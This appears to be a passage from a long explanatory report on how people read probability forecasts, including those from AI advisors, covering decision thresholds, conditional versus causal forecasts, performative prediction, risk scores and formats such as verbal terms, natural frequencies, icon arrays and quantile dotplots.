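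Experiments support the survey. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of past predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human. In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found that participants adjusted their expectations of investment returns less after an analyst's forecast if the analyst had used AI. Participants also found AI-generated forecasts less credible.

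These results are compatible with those of Steyvers and colleagues. The label "AI" makes people more sceptical, while a long and fluent answer makes them more confident, and a chatbot's forecast comes with both. These studies don't show which effect is stronger, and that may differ between a flood warning on an official website and a conversation with a chatbot that a resident uses every day. Neither effect depends much on how good the forecast is, so both make calibrated trust harder.

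### From quizzes to real forecasts

The main weakness of the case against AI advisors is that most of its evidence comes from quizzes and classification tasks. Participants judged trivia, logic puzzles, and photographs of cities and faces, all of which already had a correct answer. An advisor that is only 60% sure of a trivia answer lacks knowledge that another advisor might have, but a 60% chance of a flood may be the best forecast anyone could make. People who have learned to treat doubt as a sign of ignorance could reject a very good forecast because it is uncertain, but experiments with quiz questions can't show whether they do.

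Quizzes also leave out the confusion about events and reference classes that often leads people to misread rain forecasts, because everyone knows what it means for an answer about a city to be correct.

The best-known experiment with real forecasts gives a more favourable picture of AI advisors. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about future events. Everyone could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. One group's chatbot had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another's to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

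Both forecasting chatbots made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The chatbot with bad instructions helped about as much as the one with good instructions, which is surprising if an overconfident manner does serious harm. Without one question that had some extreme results, the improvement was 41% for the good chatbot and 29% for the bad one. This suggests that the quality of the advice did matter, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

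The experiment measured whether people's own forecasts improved, not whether they read the chatbot's forecasts correctly, and a person can improve by copying a number without understanding it. The comparison also favoured the forecasting chatbots, because the control group's model was weaker and made no predictions. Even a model instructed to be overconfident may provide useful facts that a weaker one would not. The models of early 2024 were also much worse forecasters than today's, so copying a current one would probably help more.

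*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined whether the typical errors of language models had spread to people who forecast on Metaculus, and found no sign that they had. This is reassuring about Metaculus but may not apply to non-experts, because Metaculus forecasters are experienced, have incentives to be accurate and care about calibration. There was also no way to tell which forecasters had used an AI. The paper recommends an experiment that randomly assigns AI help to some forecasters and not others.

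Schoenegger and colleagues had already done something similar with ordinary people. In their investment experiments, Stradi and Verdickt also asked about the future, but about expected returns rather than the chance of an event. None of these researchers gave residents an AI's probability for a public event, such as a flood or an election result, and asked what they thought it meant. The claim that AI advisors add their own misreadings is therefore well supported for quizzes but still mostly an inference for public forecasts.

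### Asking the chatbot what it meant

One argument for AI advisors is that people can ask them questions, unlike earlier kinds of forecast. A chatbot can explain what its percentage refers to, which a weather app usually can't do. The most common problem with rain forecasts was confusion about what event the percentage described, so a short conversation might prevent more misreadings than the chatbot's manner creates.

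Some evidence supports this. In the round trip that Petridis and colleagues tested, which is similar to asking a chatbot what it meant by "unlikely", the best models gave a number close to the one they had started with. The test was easier than a real conversation, though, because the researchers had supplied the number. A chatbot that calls a flood "unlikely" may never have worked out a percentage, in which case a resident who asks for one will get a new estimate rather than an explanation of what the chatbot meant.

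Small models can make serious errors when they explain their answers. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to give reasons for their numbers, most became more consistent, but GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another small model answered 1% for "almost certain" because it estimated how likely anyone was to type that exact question.

Participants in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues could ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked, and their forecasts improved. But the researchers did not compare them with people who simply received the chatbot's number, so the number alone may account for all of the improvement. The LSAT result suggests that explanations help when people can check them. Every follow-up question produces more explanation, and the trivia result suggests that when people can't check it, the extra text will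 make them more confident without improving their judgment.

People also have to realise that they need to ask what the chatbot means. A resident who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% has no reason to wonder whether the chatbot meant 20%, just as most participants in the city experiment saw nothing wrong with the AI's confidence scores. Ballon quotes Kejriwal's suggestion that the system should act first, by asking what a person means by a vague word or indicating how it interprets the word. A chatbot could give the percentage, the place and the period along with the word, without waiting to be asked.

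## The argument that a probability cannot justify a public decision alone

Suppose a chatbot gives a town a 20% chance of flooding on Thursday, and every resident understands the forecast correctly. They can still disagree about whether to close the schools. On the last of the four views, the most serious misreading is treating a forecast as a reason to act. A council that justifies a closure by citing "a 20% chance of flooding" has left out what the closure costs, what harm it would prevent, and who pays.

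### The decision threshold

The calculation from the salting game, where $1,000 divided by $6,000 gave a threshold of 17%, works for any decision. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent if the event happens, and p the probability of the event. Not acting costs p × L on average, so acting is the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, that is, when p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the decision threshold.

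Suppose closing the schools for a day does 1 unit of harm in lost lessons and wages, and a flood with the schools open does 8 units of harm that closing them would have prevented. Closing is justified when the chance of a flood is above 1/8, or 12.5%, so a 20% forecast justifies it. Over 100 days with this forecast, closing every time would do 100 units of harm. Staying open would do 160, because 20 of the days would bring a flood and each flood would do 8. But closing every time would also mean closing the schools on 80 days when no flood came.

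A 50% threshold for acting is right only if the preventable loss is exactly twice the cost of acting. A resident who believes officials should always wait until a flood is more likely than not will think they made a mistake on each of those 80 days, and repeated false alarms may also reduce trust in the forecaster. Other residents may infer from the school closures that a flood was likely.

L includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the flood would ruin the school's ground floor whether or not the school closed, the repairs don't count. Closing might prevent only half of the 8 units, perhaps because many pupils live in streets that would also flood. The threshold would then rise to 25%, and the 20% forecast would no longer justify closing.

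The formula minimises the average cost over many decisions. A town that could never recover from one bad flood may reasonably act at a lower probability.

### Who bears the cost

An average loss of 1 unit per family can hide large differences between families. Suppose the school has 100 families. In 20 of them, a parent is paid by the hour and the family loses 3 units if the school closes. The other 80 lose half a unit each, so the average is still 1 unit. If every family has 8 units at stake in a flood, the threshold for closing is 37.5% for the hourly-paid families and about 6% for the rest. At a 20% chance of flooding, the hourly-paid families have good reason to want the school open, and the others to want it closed.

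Everyone in this dispute has read the forecast correctly. A sharper forecast would sometimes end the argument, since both groups would keep the school open at 5% and close it at 40%. When the probability falls between the two groups' thresholds for closing, the council has to decide whose losses matter more, or compensate hourly-paid parents for the lost day.

Some considerations don't fit into C or L. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of early COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Officials set priority by category, though they could have ranked people by their predicted risk of death. Healthcare workers came near the front partly because people felt they deserved it for the dangers they had faced. The public could understand those categories and argue about them.

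Harford adds that people often learn from producing a forecast, because the work brings experts and decision makers together to think about what might happen. A council that gets a probability from an AI advisor in five minutes may miss that discussion.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

The threshold formula also assumes that acting doesn't change the chance of the event. This is true of closing schools, which has no effect on the river, but many policies are meant to change that chance.

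*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two policymakers. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires knowing only how likely rain is. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Even an excellent rain forecast wouldn't help with that decision, because it depends on whether rain dances cause rain.

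They express this by splitting the effect of an action into two parts:

total effect = direct benefit, given what happens + (change in what happens × value of that change)

An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its value depends on whether it rains. For a decision of this kind, a probability and a threshold are enough if officials know the costs and benefits. A rain dance is useless unless it brings rain, so for that kind of decision officials need a forecast of what their own action would cause.

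### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

An accurate conditional forecast from an AI advisor can still mislead an official who wants to know what a policy would do. For example, the official may ask for the chance that homes will flood if the council puts up its temporary barrier.

Suppose the barrier halves the chance that homes flood, whatever the river level. The council usually puts it up when the river is high. The results over 1,000 autumn days are as follows.

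| River level | Days with barrier | Days with flooded homes | Days without barrier | Days with flooded homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 30 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Low | 100 | 1 (1%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All days | 250 | 31 (12.4%) | 750 | 34 (4.5%) |

The correct conditional forecast is a 12.4% chance of flooded homes if the barrier goes up and 4.5% if it doesn't. The first number is higher because a high river both leads the council to put up the barrier and floods homes. Homes would flood on 4.8% of days if the council put the barrier up every day, and on 9.6% if it never did. A resident who reads the forecast as the barrier's effect would wrongly conclude that the barrier nearly triples the danger.

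In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write a conditional forecast as P(Y | X), the chance of Y on occasions when X happens, and a causal forecast as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. The forecasting company FutureSearch offers a separate tool for each. Its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends the causal tool when the customer controls the condition, such as how much to fund a project.

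A common cause is easy to miss in politics. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues after the vote.

One possible solution is to hold the common causes fixed. Comparing days with the same river level, as the first two rows of the table do, gives the barrier's true effect. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI systems could do this on a large scale by forecasting every combination of many background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method would also fail if the system left out a condition that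 mattered, such as the river level in this example.

### How well AI systems forecast effects

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what these questions meant. A newer test suggests that they now understand roughly how a condition matters, but not how much.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds. One was Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events to count how often any given event happened. A model read a report on the game and estimated the probability of an event. It was then given one fact about later turns and made a new estimate.

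When a new fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. The second forecast was typically about 34 points from the true probability. A simple rule that ignored the new fact and used how often the event had happened in other games was typically off by about 25 points, and none of the 24 models beat it.

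This does not prove that the conditions were the problem. The same models failed to beat a simple rule on ordinary Freeciv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, so they may just have understood the game poorly. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, which probably made the forecasts worse than those a paying customer would get.

The models did better on a causal question about a simulated epidemic. They read a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that forecast was easy to beat. The question also included the vaccine's exact effect, a 95% cut in the chance of infection at each exposure, and officials rarely know the strength of a new policy so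 precisely.

The best evidence on real policies comes from Vivalt, because most of the studies whose results the models forecast were randomised experiments, which measure what a treatment causes. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, those errors are about 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The true result fell inside the models' 80% ranges about 80% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

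*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on two field experiments that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants used to test the models. Four models with extra training on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After training on a small part of each experiment, the models matched the vaccination rates in most groups, but their errors in predicting the effects were indistinguishable from those of assuming no effect.

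The two studies are compatible, since Batistoni and colleagues used older models and had them imitate participants one at a time, while Vivalt gave newer models the full research plan and asked them to predict the effect. Still, the vaccination study shows that a model can be right about how many people will get vaccinated and wrong about whether paying them would raise that number. A good record on ordinary forecasts is therefore weak evidence that an AI advisor can predict what a policy will do.

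### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast is also an action, and a forecast about people, unlike a forecast of a river's flooding, can change what its subjects do.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of the 2026 book *Prophecy*, centres an objection to prediction on this point. In an interview with Five Books, she argues that predictions sound like descriptions of the world but are "closer to veiled commands". For example, someone who announces that a job will soon disappear is also implicitly telling people not to train for it. Warburton notes in *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly* that the objection doesn't apply in the same way to the weather, because predicting rain does not make it rain.

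According to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, Véliz holds that predictions about humans tend to be self-fulfilling, and that a free society needs better preparation instead of more prediction. The first claim is too general, because many predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another route. A self-defeating forecast can also be the best kind, since a warning that people will drown is most useful if everyone leaves and nobody drowns.

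Computer scientists study both cases under the name performative prediction. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam depends on the published forecast f in this way:

chance of a jam = 0.9 − 0.8 × f

The chance is 90% if nobody publishes a forecast, but if an AI advisor publishes that figure, enough drivers stay away to reduce the chance to 18%. Publishing a forecast of p changes the chance to 0.9 − 0.8p, so the only accurate forecast is 50% (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5).

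The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes accurate public economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast that matches its own consequences can exist. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that their argument needs only a link between forecast and outcome that has no sudden jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently from data, even when the link does jump.

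Perdomo also showed that such forecasts may be undesirable. The 50% traffic forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a driver choose a route. Self-fulfilling forecasts can be worse. Suppose drivers ignore a fuel shortage forecast below 50%, and shortages then happen 5% of the time. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to fill their tanks, and shortages happen 90% of the time. An advisor would be perfectly calibrated if it always published 5% or always published 90%, but publishing 90% would cause most of the shortages it predicted.

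Calibration therefore cannot show that a forecast about people is harmless. A public body that publishes such a forecast also has to ask how people will respond to it, which is another causal question.

### Decisions about individuals

The most detailed argument against using predictions as reasons for decisions concerns risk scores. Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as the use of machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about them. The definition includes COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date. It excludes flood forecasts, traffic forecasts and even systems that select which areas the police should patrol.

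The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight that were widely used and had serious consequences. They raised seven objections to these systems.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not point to a good action | A student with a high predicted chance of dropping out may just be moving to another city |
| The data record something other than what matters | Courts care about crimes, but the data show arrests |
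| The people scored differ from those in the training data | In some courts that use one risk tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Mistakes fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often |
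| People cannot easily challenge the result | A fault distorted some child-welfare scores, and the families had no way to know |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Job applicants copy keywords from the advertisement |

Better calibration would not remove the inequality between groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool estimates each defendant's chance of reoffending as either 60% or 20%, and a court detains everyone with the higher estimate. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 get the higher estimate. The court then detains 20 of the 60 people who would not have reoffended, or 33%. In another group of 100, only 20 get the higher estimate, and the court detains 8 of the 72 who would not have reoffended, or 11%. Deciding whether that difference is acceptable requires a moral judgment, however accurate the probabilities are.

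A focus on prediction can also draw attention away from better remedies. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who missed them. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) notes that, to help more students graduate, a school system could hire more counsellors or improve its tutoring instead of predicting more accurately who will drop out.

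Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, because the systems fail to deliver the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The researchers rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection. They attribute this largely to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the case against some systems therefore rests on their resemblance to others. They also accept that the required justification depends on what is at stake, so a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs much less than a court does.

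The critique faces a harder problem because somebody has to make these decisions, and people also predict badly. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each one brought large benefits at no net cost to the government. They took this as a reason to develop and test more algorithms, not necessarily to expand the ones they studied.

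### Which decisions need only a prediction

Eight years before the critique, Kleinberg and colleagues argued that umbrella decisions are common in public policy. Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers used insurance records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

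Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving those operations to lower-risk patients would prevent 10,512 futile ones a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would be wrongly refused surgery for each futile operation prevented, and that nobody asked patients whether the trade was acceptable.

Their count leaves out the people who would receive the operations instead. By the original paper's figures, only about 3% of those patients would die within the year, so the same number of operations would give more people lasting benefit. But some people would gain while others lost, as in the dispute over closing the school. The prediction also can't show who would benefit most. A patient in severe pain may want the operation despite a 24% risk of dying within the year. Wang and colleagues point out that the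 model treats patients with the same risk as if they would benefit equally.

The disagreement is about how much decision makers already know. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the payoff is known, just as everyone knows that an umbrella keeps off the rain. Wang and colleagues say that they have found no real problem in which officials could find the best action without studying causes. They are right that L is always a causal estimate, because it measures what acting would prevent. Even the 8 units in the school example rest on the assumption that pupils are safer at home. But when officials understand an action's effect well, they don't need to study it again each time, and they mainly need the probability.

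| Public decision | What officials need to forecast | Can the decision change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close schools on Thursday | Whether the river will flood | No |
| Salt the roads tonight | Whether the temperature will fall to freezing | No |
| Choose patients for joint replacement | Whether a patient will live long enough to benefit | Slightly, since surgery carries some risk |
| Detain a defendant before trial | Whether the person would commit a crime if released | Yes, through bail terms and other conditions |
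| Build a flood wall | How much the wall would reduce flooding | Yes, that is its purpose |
| Pay people to get vaccinated | How many more people would do so | Yes, that is its purpose |

Most short-term responses to the weather are therefore close to umbrella decisions, and once the council has settled the costs, a good forecast gives it much of what it needs to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues put pretrial detention in the same category, but it belongs there only if the court must either detain or release. If the court can also set bail or send reminders, it needs to know what effect each option would have.

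The case for a large reform depends on whether it will cause the change officials want, and they can get this badly wrong. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British reform of 2014 that handed the supervision of many offenders to private companies and paid them by results. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits and started without a pilot. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. With an accurate forecast of each offender's chance of reoffending, the ministry still would not have known whether the new contracts would lower that chance.

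## Which formats are read most accurately

Whether to close the schools depends mainly on the chance of a flood, which officials can state as "unlikely", as 20%, as 20 days out of 100 or with a picture. People who think probabilities mislead the public expect the choice of format to make little difference, while those who think the public can use probabilities expect a good format to prevent most misreadings.

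Some studies of forecast formats test whether people read the forecast correctly, some test whether people make better decisions, and many only ask which format people prefer or trust. The results can conflict. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, point to research in which people did not always prefer the format they understood best. While introducing probability forecasts to German road workers, they also noticed that stated preferences can differ from what people choose in practice.

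### Words against numbers

The largest study of verbal probabilities, meaning words or phrases for a chance, tested terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC assigns each term a range, such as at least 90% for "very likely" and at most 33% for "unlikely". David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and colleagues showed more than 11,000 people in 24 countries eight sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. According to Fordham University, the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, and only a small minority answered above 90%. People's numbers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

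A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, which is at least three times the chance the IPCC meant.

Printing the numerical range next to the probability word helped in every country. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the small share of people whose reading matched the IPCC's, but they may still have been a minority.

Where the range appears also matters. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Budescu's team let some people consult the IPCC's table of definitions and gave others the range inside each sentence. People who saw the range in the sentence did better. An AI advisor would probably prevent more misreadings by putting the range next to "unlikely" in its answer than by defining the word on a help page.

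These experiments did not test whether the word adds anything to the number, because nobody saw the number alone. Mandel and Irwin added that comparison, using NATO's definitions of "likely" (60–90%) and "unlikely" (10–40%). Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a fictional intelligence report on 1,000 displaced civilians. The report used a word, a range or both to give the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The middle column includes only participants who had seen NATO's definitions beforehand.

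| What people read | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Only the number helped people read the forecasts accurately. People who saw only a word barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", with a median answer at or near 50% for both. Some of them may have meant "I don't know", but people still read numbers more accurately than words after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%.

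Even when they could see the range, 31% of people gave a best estimate outside it. Carelessness probably explains some of this, since 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside the range set by their own lowest and highest estimates. The task was also easy, because participants could succeed by repeating a number from the screen. The experiment is good evidence that numbers convey the intended probability more accurately than words, but weaker evidence that people know how to use that probability.

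People also give estimates too close to the middle when words describe the chance of a medicine's side effects. This can lead them to overestimate small risks, whereas with the climate terms they underestimated near-certainties. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, the patients put the chance of a "common" side effect at 34% when they saw the word and 8% when they saw the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

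Adding a word to a numerical probability can make people read it less accurately. Mandel and Irwin cite a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read "up to 1 in 10" alone.

Specialists also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland put "likely" at 48% on average, with answers from 8% to 64%, all below the IPCC's minimum of 66%. Official scales conflict too, so a 63% chance is "likely" on NATO's scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's.

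Forecasters still use words partly because they find words easier to produce than numbers. Mandel and Irwin report that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, and that one study found the US National Weather Service used words in 99.9% of the probability forecasts it tweeted.

Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that a number can look more exact than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. Vague words and numerical ranges both avoid this, but ranges are usually clearer. Kause and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood ranges better when they included both a lower and an upper number. A single limit can also make a quantity seem large or small. In Teigen's example, "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while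 "less than 200" suggests that fewer came than expected. An AI advisor whose 20% estimate is uncertain would do better to write "between 10% and 30%" than "below 30%".

Numbers also matter for decisions because people act at different thresholds. In a survey reported by Fundel and colleagues, German emergency managers said how likely a storm would have to be before they started to prepare. About 30% of them said 50%, and about 35% said 70%. A warning that a storm is "likely" can't serve both groups, because "likely" may mean a 60% chance, which is high enough for the first group but too low for the second.

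### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

A forecaster who thinks the chance of a flood is 20% could write either "a flood is unlikely" or "there is a small chance of a flood". Both are accurate, but they emphasize opposite outcomes. Teigen (2025) calls this property "directionality". Phrases such as "a chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" and "an uncertainty" draw attention to it not happening.

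The difference comes from grammar as well as from the size of the chance. "Unlikely" is a negation, so people naturally follow it with reasons why the event won't occur, as in "A flood is unlikely, because the rain is easing." "A small chance" affirms that the event could occur, so they naturally follow it with reasons why it might, as in "There is a small chance of a flood, because the ground is already soaked." *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) points out that a phrase's direction, positive or negative, is separate from the level of probability. "A small chance" is positive although the probability is low, and a negative phrase such as "not quite sure" can describe a high probability.

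Readers may take the direction as advice. Someone who reads that a flood is "unlikely" may see no need to move the car, but may move it if the forecast says "a small chance" instead. Mandel and Irwin warn that such implied recommendations can bias policy. A percentage can still imply a direction, because "a 20% chance" contains the word "chance", so a council that replaces "unlikely" with "a 20% chance" changes the direction of its forecast as well as its precision.

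"Unlikely" can also suggest that the event won't happen at all. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people named outcomes that fitted such words. When asked for an "improbable" exam grade, they tended to choose one that no student had received, though a grade received by a few students would have been a better answer.

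This seems to contradict the climate study, in which people's numbers for "unlikely" were too high, but the two tasks are different. People may stay near the middle of the scale when they have to put a number on "unlikely", yet imagine something that never happens when asked for an example. A resident could rate the chance of an "unlikely" flood at 35% and still picture a day without one.

If a forecaster uses both a word and a number, their order may matter. The *Guidance* reports a study by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to name outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one.

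### Percentages against frequencies

A frequency format states a chance as a count of cases, such as "20 out of 100 days". Counts are most useful when people have to combine several probabilities, for example to interpret a medical test result.

Suppose 2% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result to 10% of those who don't. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is

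(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%

The chance that someone who tests positive has a disease is easier to work out from counts of people than from percentages. Suppose 2% of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 98 test positive. So 18 of the 116 people who test positive have the disease, or about 16%. Readers who see only the percentages may answer 90%, which is the chance of a positive result for someone who has the disease.

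Counts of this kind, called natural frequencies, help because they reflect the size of each group. The 90% and the 10% apply to groups of very different sizes, so a reader given percentages has to multiply each by the size of its group. The counts 18 and 98 are the results of that multiplication. Rewriting the percentages as "90 out of 100 people with the disease" and "10 out of 100 people without it" would lose this advantage, because both groups would then look the same size.

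Natural frequencies help, but most people still get these problems wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 20 years of such experiments in a meta-analysis and found that about 24% of people solved the problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given percentages.

In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people saw test results in two formats. They rated natural frequencies much easier to understand than odds and likelihood ratios, but judged the test more accurate when they saw the odds and ratios. (A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in people with and without the disease; for a positive result in the example, it is 90/10, or 9.) A format can affect how accurate people think a system is, as well as how well they understand it.

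The term "natural frequencies" also has a second, potentially confusing meaning. In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, which reviewed 17 earlier reviews of risk communication, 12 of them about health, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) use it for frequencies with the same denominator, such as "1 in 10" and "2 in 10". A common denominator is best for comparing two risks, because some readers give too little attention to the second number in pairs such as "1 in 10" and "1 in 5". Natural frequencies in the original sense are best for combining probabilities, which can require different denominators. In the medical example, 18 of the 20 people with the disease test positive, as do 98 of the 980 without it.

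A flood alarm run by an AI advisor poses the same problem as a medical test. If its developer advertises that it detects 90% of floods, residents can't tell how often a flood follows an alarm. If floods are as rare as the disease and false alarms are as common as the test's false positives, a flood follows only about 16% of alarms. Residents could see this directly if the developer reported that "of the last 116 alarms, 18 were followed by a flood."

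The case for counts ("20 out of 100") over percentages ("a 20% chance") is weaker for a single forecast, because readers have nothing to combine. In the salting game, students made decisions of almost the same quality whether they saw the chance of freezing as a percentage or as a number of days. The systematic review of medicine package inserts found signs that some readers understand counts more accurately than percentages. Craig and colleagues found no consensus in the weather research on whether percentages, frequencies or odds are best.

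Counts may still help indirectly, because they prompt forecasters to name the reference class. A forecaster can write "20%" without saying what it is a percentage of, but "20 out of 100" is obviously incomplete without a noun such as "days" or "computer runs". Naming the class isn't always enough, since many people in the rain studies found the phrase "days like tomorrow" odd.

Some frequency formats are confusing. Hydrologists call a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year a "1-in-100-year flood". Craig and colleagues report that people misread such phrases, especially when a flood of that size has happened recently. If the chance is the same every year, someone who lives in a town for 30 years after such a flood has a 26% chance of seeing at least one more (1 − 0.99³⁰), but a resident may think the town is safe for the next 99 years.

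### Icon arrays and dotplots

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100, with 20 in a different colour to show a 20% chance. Readers can see the 20 and the 80 together, which makes it harder to ignore the denominator. Craig and colleagues conclude that icon arrays and bar charts generally improve understanding, and recommend trying icon arrays for climate forecasts.

That recommendation is reasonable, but it rests mainly on health research. Several of the reviews behind it found mixed results, and a review of flood communication found results too varied to support any conclusion. Icon arrays in medicine also often show people who will be affected, so a resident used to them might take 20 coloured figures to mean that 20 out of 100 residents will be flooded. Squares on a calendar would represent days more clearly.

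An icon array shows the chance of one event, while a quantile dotplot shows a range of possible outcomes, using dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability. Suppose an AI advisor forecasts that the river will peak at 3.0 metres on Thursday, and that its possible peaks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. To draw the forecast with 20 dots, a designer divides the curve into 20 slices of 5% probability each, places a dot at the middle of each slice, and stacks the dots that represent similar river heights.

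| Peak height of the river | Dots, each a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 m | ● |
| 2.0–2.5 m | ● ● ● |
| 2.5–3.0 m | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 3.0–3.5 m | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 3.5–4.0 m | ● ● ● |
| 4.0–4.5 m | ● |

If the flood wall is 3.5 metres high, a reader can count the four dots above that height, each representing a 5% chance, and conclude that the chance of a flood is 20%. Someone whose house floods only when the river passes 4 metres can count one dot, for a chance of 5%. Readers can use the same picture for different thresholds, whereas a single percentage applies only to the threshold its author chose.

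The main weakness is that small risks may not be shown. With 20 dots, an outcome with less than a 2.5% chance may get no dot, even though a 2% chance of a flood can justify moving belongings upstairs. Using more dots solves this problem but makes them harder to count.

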